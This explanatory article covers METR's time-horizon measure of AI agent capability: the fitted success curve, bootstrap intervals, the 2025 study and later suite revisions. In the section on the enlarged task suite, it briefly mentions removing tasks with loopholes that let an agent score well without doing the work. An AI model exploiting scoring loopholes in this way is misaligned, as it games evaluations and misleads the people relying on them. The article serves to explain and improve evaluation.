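# Time horizons of AI agents, and how to test whether a newer model is better

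## What a time horizon is, and why an estimate of one is uncertain

A time horizon measures how capable an AI agent is by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated horizons for models from 2019 onwards and found that the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. Newspapers, forecasters and campaigners now use METR's chart of these estimates as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. But each point on the chart is a statistical estimate from a limited set of tasks, and its margin of error is often wider than the gap to the next model.

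### From runs to a horizon

A language model by itself only produces text. To have it do a piece of work, METR joins it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The model and scaffold together form the agent. The choice of scaffold matters enough that the testers make it before the real test, using a small separate set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon therefore describes an agent, though nearly everyone, including METR, quotes it under the model's name.

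A task consists of written instructions, a place to submit the solution and a program that scores it. The shortest tasks in the 2025 paper, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a Python tool for testing trades by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. METR wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

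The human time of a task is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to make timed attempts, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful ones (for one attempt of an hour and another of four hours, that is two hours). Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates and similar substitutes. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it ends in success or failure. METR launches six runs per task, around a thousand per agent, and the success rate is the share of runs that succeed.

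*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the exact definition. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that an agent succeeds in one attempt at a task drawn at random from all tasks of a certain kind with human time *t*. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p*(*t*) = 0.5, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which *p*(*t*) = 0.8. The 80% horizon is always shorter because *p*(*t*) falls as *t* grows. METR estimates *p*(*t*) by fitting a falling curve to the runs. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as reported on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A gap of that size is normal, since the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

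An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at two-hour tasks might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. METR found a mixture of the two in GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around its time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and succeeded in only some runs on the rest.

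If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is about one in six, not one in two, because the failure makes it more likely that the task is in the third that GPT-5 always fails. This assumes, for simplicity, that GPT-5 has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks.

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to count how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. If the runs were independent, with the probabilities that the fitted curves imply, about 60% of these sets of runs would be unanimous. The actual share was 83%. Repeating a run therefore adds rather little information, and an agent's score depends heavily on which tasks it is given.

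### Two misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would take, and they serve only to measure how demanding the task is. They don't mean, as many people assume, that the agent can work unattended for two hours. METR corrects this misreading in its list of frequently asked questions, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, repeats the correction. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

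How long an agent runs is a separate quantity from its time horizon, and a long run is not in itself a good sign. The main example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is a run of 98 actions that took 22 minutes and included a message to the wrong person. According to the paper, repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Writing for METR, one of the 2025 study's main authors prefers to describe the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

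METR's tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It is therefore also a misreading to think that a two-hour horizon covers all the work a person can do in two hours, or that an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over every job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR's timings are also closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of an experienced employee who already knows the project. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The critic Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and METR's staff largely agree. Some work is worth automating only if the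 agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Time horizons can differ greatly even between settings within AI research. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's figures, the company's agents independently complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35% of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. The rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that serves them to users. The 50% horizon on this work is presumably a few hours at most, whereas METR's chart had already reached sixteen hours in May 2026 with a model from another company, Anthropic.

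The comparison is loose because the models differ and, as OpenAI cautions, its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. Naam still concludes from such data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do at work. That seems a fair criticism of anyone who applies the chart to whole jobs, but it is less persuasive against the estimates themselves, which concern the tasks in METR's suite and similar tasks.

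### Why horizons are compared in doublings

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at 2 seconds and that of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 110 minutes. An extra hour would multiply GPT-2's horizon by about 1,800 but lengthen a twenty-hour horizon by only 5%. Researchers therefore compare horizons by their ratio, and the natural unit is the doubling. The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of the longer divided by the shorter, which comes to nearly twelve for GPT-2 and o3.

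If one horizon is 50% longer than another, it is ahead by log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 of a doubling. At the pace in the 2025 paper, one doubling every 207 days, that is about four months of progress. Doublings are also a suitable unit for the errors, because those are multiplicative too. METR's error margins have historically been about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction.

Equal steps on this scale may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. By that estimate, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Doublings reflect equal gains in ability more reliably for horizons above half an hour.

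### Another set of tasks, another number

METR cannot test an agent on every software task, so it tests on a sample. A different sample would have produced a different estimate of the horizon. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the true value that is due to chance in which tasks were sampled.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and estimated the horizons of 14 models again, which was close to drawing a second sample of tasks. The estimates changed but generally stayed within METR's earlier margins. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Lee (2026) read the second figure off the chart that April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR had also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting between the two estimates, so the new tasks may not account for the whole change. Removing tasks can have a larger effect.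 When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, while those of the other models stayed about the same.

Normally there is no second suite of tasks to compare against, so the bootstrap estimates the sampling error from the one suite available. It treats that suite as if it were the whole population of tasks and draws new samples from it with replacement, each as large as the original. In each new sample, some tasks then appear more than once and others are missing.

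Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks once each, passing six (P) and failing four (F). The table has the original list and two redraws.

| Tasks in the list | Results | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | P F P P F P F P P F | 6 |
| First redraw: 4, 9, 2, 2, 7, 10, 1, 4, 5, 8 | P P F F F F P P F P | 5 |
| Second redraw: 3, 8, 8, 1, 5, 10, 9, 7, 4, 6 | P P P P F F P F P P | 7 |

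A computer repeats this, say, 10,000 times, records the success rate each time and sorts the results. Cutting off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% leaves a range from 30% to 90%. So the agent that scored 60% could be rather poor at such tasks or very good at them. With 60 passes on 100 tasks, the range would shrink to about 50% to 70%, because its width falls only in proportion to the square root of the number of tasks.

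The range from 30% to 90% is an approximate 95% confidence interval. This means that if many researchers each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, though the approximation is rough with only ten tasks. An interval for a horizon works the same way, except that each redraw produces a new fitted curve and therefore a new horizon, and METR redraws groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A researcher who co-wrote the 2025 study and writes for METR says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

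The bootstrap only resamples the tasks that METR already has, so even this wide interval doesn't account for any type of work that is missing from the suite.

A confidence interval gives a range for a quantity, while a significance test checks only whether chance alone could easily have produced a result. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect or difference. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

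The null hypothesis is that the agent above passes exactly half of all such tasks in the long run. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a score at least as far from five out of ten, in either direction, as the one observed. For six passes it is about 75%, so they are no evidence against the hypothesis. For nine passes it would be about 2%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. Kwa and colleagues report one such result for o3, whose horizon was above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006.

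The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so a p-value of 2% does not mean that the hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true. A large p-value also does not establish that two models are equally good, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

If a new model's estimated horizon is 50% longer than its predecessor's, the new model may be better, or the tasks may have favoured it. In the figures that tdo quoted, o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 50% longer. (With the 110 minutes that the 2025 paper gives for o3, the gain would be only about a quarter.) A 50% gain is 0.58 of a doubling, well inside the usual margin of one doubling each way. But those margins apply to each model separately, and a sample of easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together. A paired comparison, which tests both models on the same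 tasks, can therefore cancel part of the error.

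## METR's 2025 study: from task runs to a time horizon with an interval

METR still computes time horizons much as it did in its first study, so any comparison of its estimates depends on that study's assumptions. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 leading models on 170 tasks. The models ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. These details come from the paper's first version, dated March 2025. The paper was presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. A revised version adds o3, and a few of its figures differ slightly.

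### The tasks and their human times

The tasks come from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work, such as choosing the right file or completing a line of code |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
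| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

HCAST's shortest tasks take about a minute, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than that. METR therefore wrote the SWAA tasks, all before seeing any AI attempts, to extend the range down to a second. The SWAA tasks are almost uninformative for newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 100% of its SWAA runs, 58% of its HCAST runs and 4% of its RE-Bench runs, so its horizon depends almost entirely on HCAST.

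The human times come from more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286. For HCAST, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. In a geometric mean, an attempt that takes half the typical time and one that takes double the typical time cancel out, which suits a method that measures in doublings. For the 21 HCAST tasks with no successful timed attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time themselves.

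The people who attempted RE-Bench were told to get the best result they could, so they had no finishing time to record. METR set the human time for these tasks at eight hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. All these human times contain errors, partly because METR discards failed attempts.

### From scores to weighted successes

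Each model made about eight runs per task, and a program scored each run between 0 and 1. On many tasks only 0 and 1 are possible. For the rest, METR set a threshold and counted any run that reached it as a success. In HCAST the threshold is the target score the human had to reach. In RE-Bench it is the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold therefore counts as a failure, which matters most on the hardest tasks. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon nearly doubled, from 59 minutes to almost two hours. They think the continuous scores extract more information from RE-Bench but overstate the horizon, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than human-level work in half of all runs.

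Some tasks are close variants of each other. One HCAST family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make the others. If every task counted equally, an agent that is good at making crosswords would get too much credit for it. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A task with no variants has weight 1, while each task in a family of 16 has weight 1/4, so the whole family has weight 4.

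The square root is a compromise between counting the family 16 times and counting it once. The paper gives no further justification for it, but when METR later removed the weights altogether, the horizons changed by less than 10%.

### The fitted curve

METR now has, for each task, a human time, a weight and the agent's success rate. It fits this equation to them:

*p* = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

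- *p* is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds in one run at the task.
- *t* is the human time of the task.
- *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as *t*.
- log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is the number of doublings from the task's human time up to the horizon. It is negative if the task is longer than the horizon.
- β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
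- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5.

When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, as the definition of *h* requires. The slope β determines how the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) change with the human time. Each doubling of that time multiplies the odds by e^(−β).

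If an agent has *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.6 per doubling, its odds of success are 1 on a one-hour task, and each doubling of task length multiplies them by e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

| Human time | Doublings below the horizon | Value inside σ | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1.2 | 3.32 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
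| 2 hours | −1 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −2 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −3 | −1.8 | 0.17 | 14% |

This is a gentle decline. The agent fails almost a quarter of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, yet it completes one in seven of its attempts at tasks that take a person a full working day. (With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the same curve would have a β of 0.87, so published slopes are comparable only if they use the same base.)

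METR chooses the values of *h* and β whose curve makes the observed results most probable. Suppose the agent passes six of eight runs at a 15-minute task. The curve above predicts a success rate of 77%, so any particular sequence of six passes and two failures has a probability of 0.77⁶ × 0.23², or about 1.1%. A curve that predicted 95% would give the same sequence a probability of only 0.2%, so the first curve fits this task's results better. A computer multiplies the logarithm of each task's probability by the task's weight, adds up the results, and searches for the *h* and β that give the highest total.

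Until March 2026, METR's program also subtracted a penalty for large values of β. Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme fits, but METR now considers this one a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Correcting the mistake reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The equation comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. An item response model estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. METR instead sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of its human time. It can therefore estimate each model's horizon independently of other models, in minutes rather than on an abstract scale of ability. But METR has to treat all tasks with the same human time as equally hard. It also assumes that success follows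 this particular curve, though other curves fit the data about as well.

Human time predicts a task's difficulty fairly well on average. The correlation between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success rate on it is −0.91. But other factors also make a task hard. After allowing for task length, Kwa and colleagues still found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models' results, which means that models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

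### From the 50% to the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The expression inside σ is the logarithm of the odds, so the human time *t* at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time satisfies

β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) = 1.386.

Dividing by β and rearranging gives log₂ *t* = log₂ *h* − 1.386/β, and therefore

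80% horizon = *h* · 2^(−1.386/β).

With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about one fifth as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour therefore has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes imply a slope of about 0.70, and GPT-5's horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes imply about 0.57. GPT-5 had the longer horizon at both levels, and its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

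The 80% horizon is read from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) warns that neither the 20% nor the 80% horizon is fully independent of the 50% horizon. In the example, the 20% horizon is 2.31 doublings above one hour, or about five hours. The 50% horizon is always the geometric mean of the 20% and 80% horizons. If a new model beats an old one at both 50% and 80%, the win at 80% adds much less evidence than it seems to.

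The same formula gives a horizon for any success rate, including rates at which the result is no longer credible. For the agent in the example, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. This number depends on the exact shape of the curve near 99% success, where a single broken task or scoring error could change it greatly. METR does not publish 99% horizons for this reason, and because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

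### The interval

METR computes the margin of error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the data at three levels:

1. Draw task families at random with replacement, as many as there are in the suite.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family contains.
3. For each task drawn, draw runs with replacement, as many as the agent made at that task.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve to the redrawn data and record the horizon.
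5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 10,000 horizons.
6. Sort the horizons and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining ones span the 95% confidence interval.

The simpler method of pooling all the runs and redrawing them one at a time would make the interval too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent, which they are not. With eight runs at each of 170 tasks, the pool would hold 1,360 runs.

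A hypothetical example shows how large the error would be. On a suite of 170 tasks, an agent performs as GPT-5 did near its horizon. It always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third and has an even chance on each of the rest, so its true success rate is 50%. If all 1,360 runs were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) would be √(0.25/1,360), or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would extend about 2.7 points in each direction.

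The probability of success differs between tasks, with a variance of 1/6, which further runs at the same tasks do not reduce. Outcomes also vary between runs at the same task, with an average variance of 1/12, which averaging over eight runs reduces to 1/96. With 170 tasks, the standard error is therefore √((1/6 + 1/96)/170), or 3.2 points, and the interval extends 6.3 points in each direction. Redrawing single runs would have made the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

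The calculation also shows that METR could gain little from more runs at each task. Even with unlimited runs, the interval would extend 6.1 points in each direction. Doubling the number of tasks instead would reduce that to about 4.5 points.

The same problem arises with families of tasks. If METR redrew tasks without regard to family, nearly every redraw would contain some crossword tasks, and the interval would barely account for the possibility that another suite has none. Redrawing whole families leaves the crosswords out of about 37% of redraws and includes them at least twice in about 26%.

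The resulting interval shows how much the horizon might have differed with other tasks of the same general kind. It is too wide for comparisons in which the tasks stay the same. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used framework called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, well inside an interval of 49 to 171 minutes, so one might have attributed the change to chance.

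METR also compared the scores task by task with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is too large to be easily explained by chance. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o had scored significantly higher under Vivaria. The difference was hard to see from the interval because most of the interval's width came from the choice of tasks, which was the same in both tests.

### What the study found

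In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary with the same title as the paper, reports that the best models almost always succeeded on tasks of less than 4 minutes and succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about 4 hours. The curve implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons fits these results reasonably well, predicting 94% success at 4 minutes and 11% at 8 hours. The fit is worse at around one minute, where success rates jump at the boundary between SWAA and HCAST.

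Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The horizons had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. The revised version, which includes o3, gives 207 days. The line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days. Both horizons come from the same curves, so their doubling times should be similar unless the slopes changed a lot over the years.

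The doubling time has a much narrower interval than most of the horizons used to estimate it. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors shared across models, which move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. They are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

An error in the doubling time also affects forecasts more than an error in a model's horizon. Going from o1's 39-minute horizon to one working month (167 hours) would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at roughly the measured pace. AI would reach the one-month horizon 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long. The study's extrapolation put the date between late 2028 and early 2031, with a stated probability of 80%. That range covers only statistical error in the past trend and assumes that the trend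 continues.

METR's staff also read failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work, whereas o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, so these counts are better evidence of what the models did wrong than of how much better o1 was.

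### Checks on other data

The long trend depends on three early models that could do little beyond the SWAA tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without SWAA, using only models from 2023 onwards, and found a doubling time of 191 days. In the revised version, this figure is 172 days, compared with 207 days for the whole period. The difference is still within the margin of error.

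METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. The horizons of six models again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. The paper argues convincingly that much of this difference comes from the human times rather than from faster progress on real work.

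Annotators estimated the times in SWE-bench Verified by imagining an engineer already familiar with the code. METR had people attempt four of the problems in the category "less than 15 minutes". The attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean was 33 minutes, but the analysis had assumed 3.9. For two problems in the category of one to four hours, the estimates were about right. If the human times are too short only for the easy problems, the horizons of weak models come out too short and progress looks too fast. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The gap between the two models was 2.6 doublings on METR's tasks and almost six on SWE-bench Verified.

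Six problems are too few to correct the figures, but they show that errors in human times can change the trend itself if the errors are larger for short tasks than for long ones.

In the last of these checks, METR tested three models on five pieces of work from its own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates roughly matched what METR's curves predict from the contractors' times, but were lower than the curves predict from the maintainers' times. In the most extreme case, maintainers needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, a contractor took over an hour and a half, and the models failed all 30 runs. With only five tasks, the check could have revealed little beyond a large mismatch.

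### Messier tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. To find out whether this matters, METR's staff and contractors rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake could be irreversible, whether the environment changed while the agent worked, and whether the agent lacked a way to check its answer. A task scored one point for each kind that applied.

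The models did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8% lower, though messiness explained only a quarter of the variation between tasks that remained after accounting for length. But progress was similar on messier and tidier tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

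This gives some reassurance about the trend, but less about the horizons themselves. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The two halves therefore compare tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since METR chose the 16 factors partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time.

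A small experiment shows how hard it is to predict the effect of mess. METR took a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. The time humans took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report's name as written in the question, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

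### How the estimates have changed

METR has since replaced these 2025 horizons with estimates from its enlarged task suite of January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizons of older and newer models moved in opposite directions.

| Model | Horizon before January 2026 (95% interval) | Horizon in January 2026 (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
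| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) | +55% |

The correction of the fitting mistake in March 2026 probably explains why GPT-5's figure later fell from 214 minutes to about three hours.

The old intervals contain all the new estimates in the table except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But the gap between that model and GPT-5 grew from 4.0 to 5.9 doublings, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. So the argument that a different set of tasks would shift all the horizons together is only partly right. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks that take a few minutes and GPT-5's on tasks that take several hours, and new tasks can be harder than the old ones at one length and easier at another. Errors are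 more likely to cancel when the two models being compared have similar horizons, such as a model and its immediate successor.

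## Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview: too few long tasks

METR needs longer tasks to measure agents with longer horizons, and in late 2025 it began to run out of them. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind its estimates took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already complete many of them. A month later, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest it had published, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly less than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had added to its chart in November.

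METR doubted the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's explanation that the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit. METR would be surprised if the true horizon were more than 20 hours, given its experience with the model and the model's results on other tests.

The interval is lopsided even when measured in doublings. The lower limit is 1.4 doublings below the estimate and the upper limit is 2.1 above it. The usual margin is about one doubling each way. A flat success curve widened the interval in both directions, and the shortage of long tasks raised the upper limit further.

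### A flat success curve

The two horizons determine the slope of the curve, β. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes is 10.7 times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. The slope was about 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.57 for GPT-5. For Opus 4.5, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by only a third. Its curve predicts 43% success on 8-hour tasks, 33% on 16-hour tasks and 26% on 30-hour tasks, the longest in METR's suite. GPT-5's curve predicts 11% at 30 hours.

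When the curve is flat, a small error in the success rate also causes a large error in the horizon. Suppose Opus 4.5's true success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes is 60% rather than 50%. The odds of success at that length are then 1.5. With a slope of 0.41, they fall to 1, which is a 50% success rate, after about one more doubling of task length, so the true horizon is more than nine and a half hours. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steeper slope, the same error would lengthen the horizon by half instead of doubling it.

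METR attributes the flat curve to Opus 4.5 doing unusually well on longer tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that the model passed about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks. The first group consists mostly of cybersecurity tasks, so the type of work probably explains this reversal better than the length does. METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer. It predicts 57% success at 3 hours, which is far too high for the first group, and 43% at 8 hours, which is a little too low for the second. The horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

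According to the same discussion, METR had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* wrongly described the whole test as having only 14 samples. The suite had 170 tasks, but most were too short to show much about a model this strong.

### Why the upper limit is so high

To estimate a horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. The many passes on shorter tasks keep the estimate from being too low, but only failures on long tasks keep it from being too high, and some bootstrap redraws contain few such failures.

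Suppose a suite has tasks of two lengths. It has hundreds of 30-minute tasks, and the agent passes 80% of them in nearly every redraw. It has only ten 8-hour tasks, each from a different family, and the agent always passes the same four and fails the other six. A curve with two parameters can match two success rates exactly, so the curve fitted to each redraw goes through both. The table shows where that curve crosses 50%, depending on how many 8-hour failures the redraw includes.

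| Failures among the ten 8-hour tasks | Share of redraws | Slope β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | 0.69 | 2 hours |
| 7 | 21% | 0.56 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 (as in the original suite) | 25% | 0.45 | 4.3 hours |
| 5 | 20% | 0.35 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 11% | 0.25 | 25 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 0.13 | 625 hours |

Two extra failures reduce the horizon from 4.3 hours to 2, while two fewer raise it to 25. The increase is much larger because fewer failures also flatten the curve, and a flatter curve takes many more doublings of task length to fall to 50%. About 1% of redraws have two failures or fewer. In those, the agent does at least as well on 8-hour tasks as on 30-minute ones, so the curve never falls to 50%.

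The 95% interval in this example runs from 1.5 to 625 hours. With twenty 8-hour tasks and the same success rate, it would run from 2 to 25 hours. Adding longer tasks would also narrow the interval. The curve with the 625-hour horizon predicts 64% success on 32-hour tasks. If the suite also had ten of those and the agent failed eight, redraws would therefore rarely produce such a curve.

METR's suite has tasks of many lengths between half an hour and eight hours, and these constrain the curve, which is why the real upper limit was 20 hours and not several hundred. But METR had the same problem at the long end. It had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and seven of these were the RE-Bench tasks, whose human time METR had set at exactly eight hours. That left at most seven longer tasks to test a model whose interval extended to 20 hours.

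### What the enlarged suite changed

METR's January 2026 suite, TH1.1, more than doubled the number of long tasks. All 73 new tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the first study and added them once they passed its quality checks. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
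|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

On this suite METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate itself rose by only 11%, or 0.15 of a doubling. The upper limit, however, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is about 12 hours. METR's doubts about a 20-hour horizon had been reasonable. (METR made these estimates before it corrected its fitting mistake in March 2026.)

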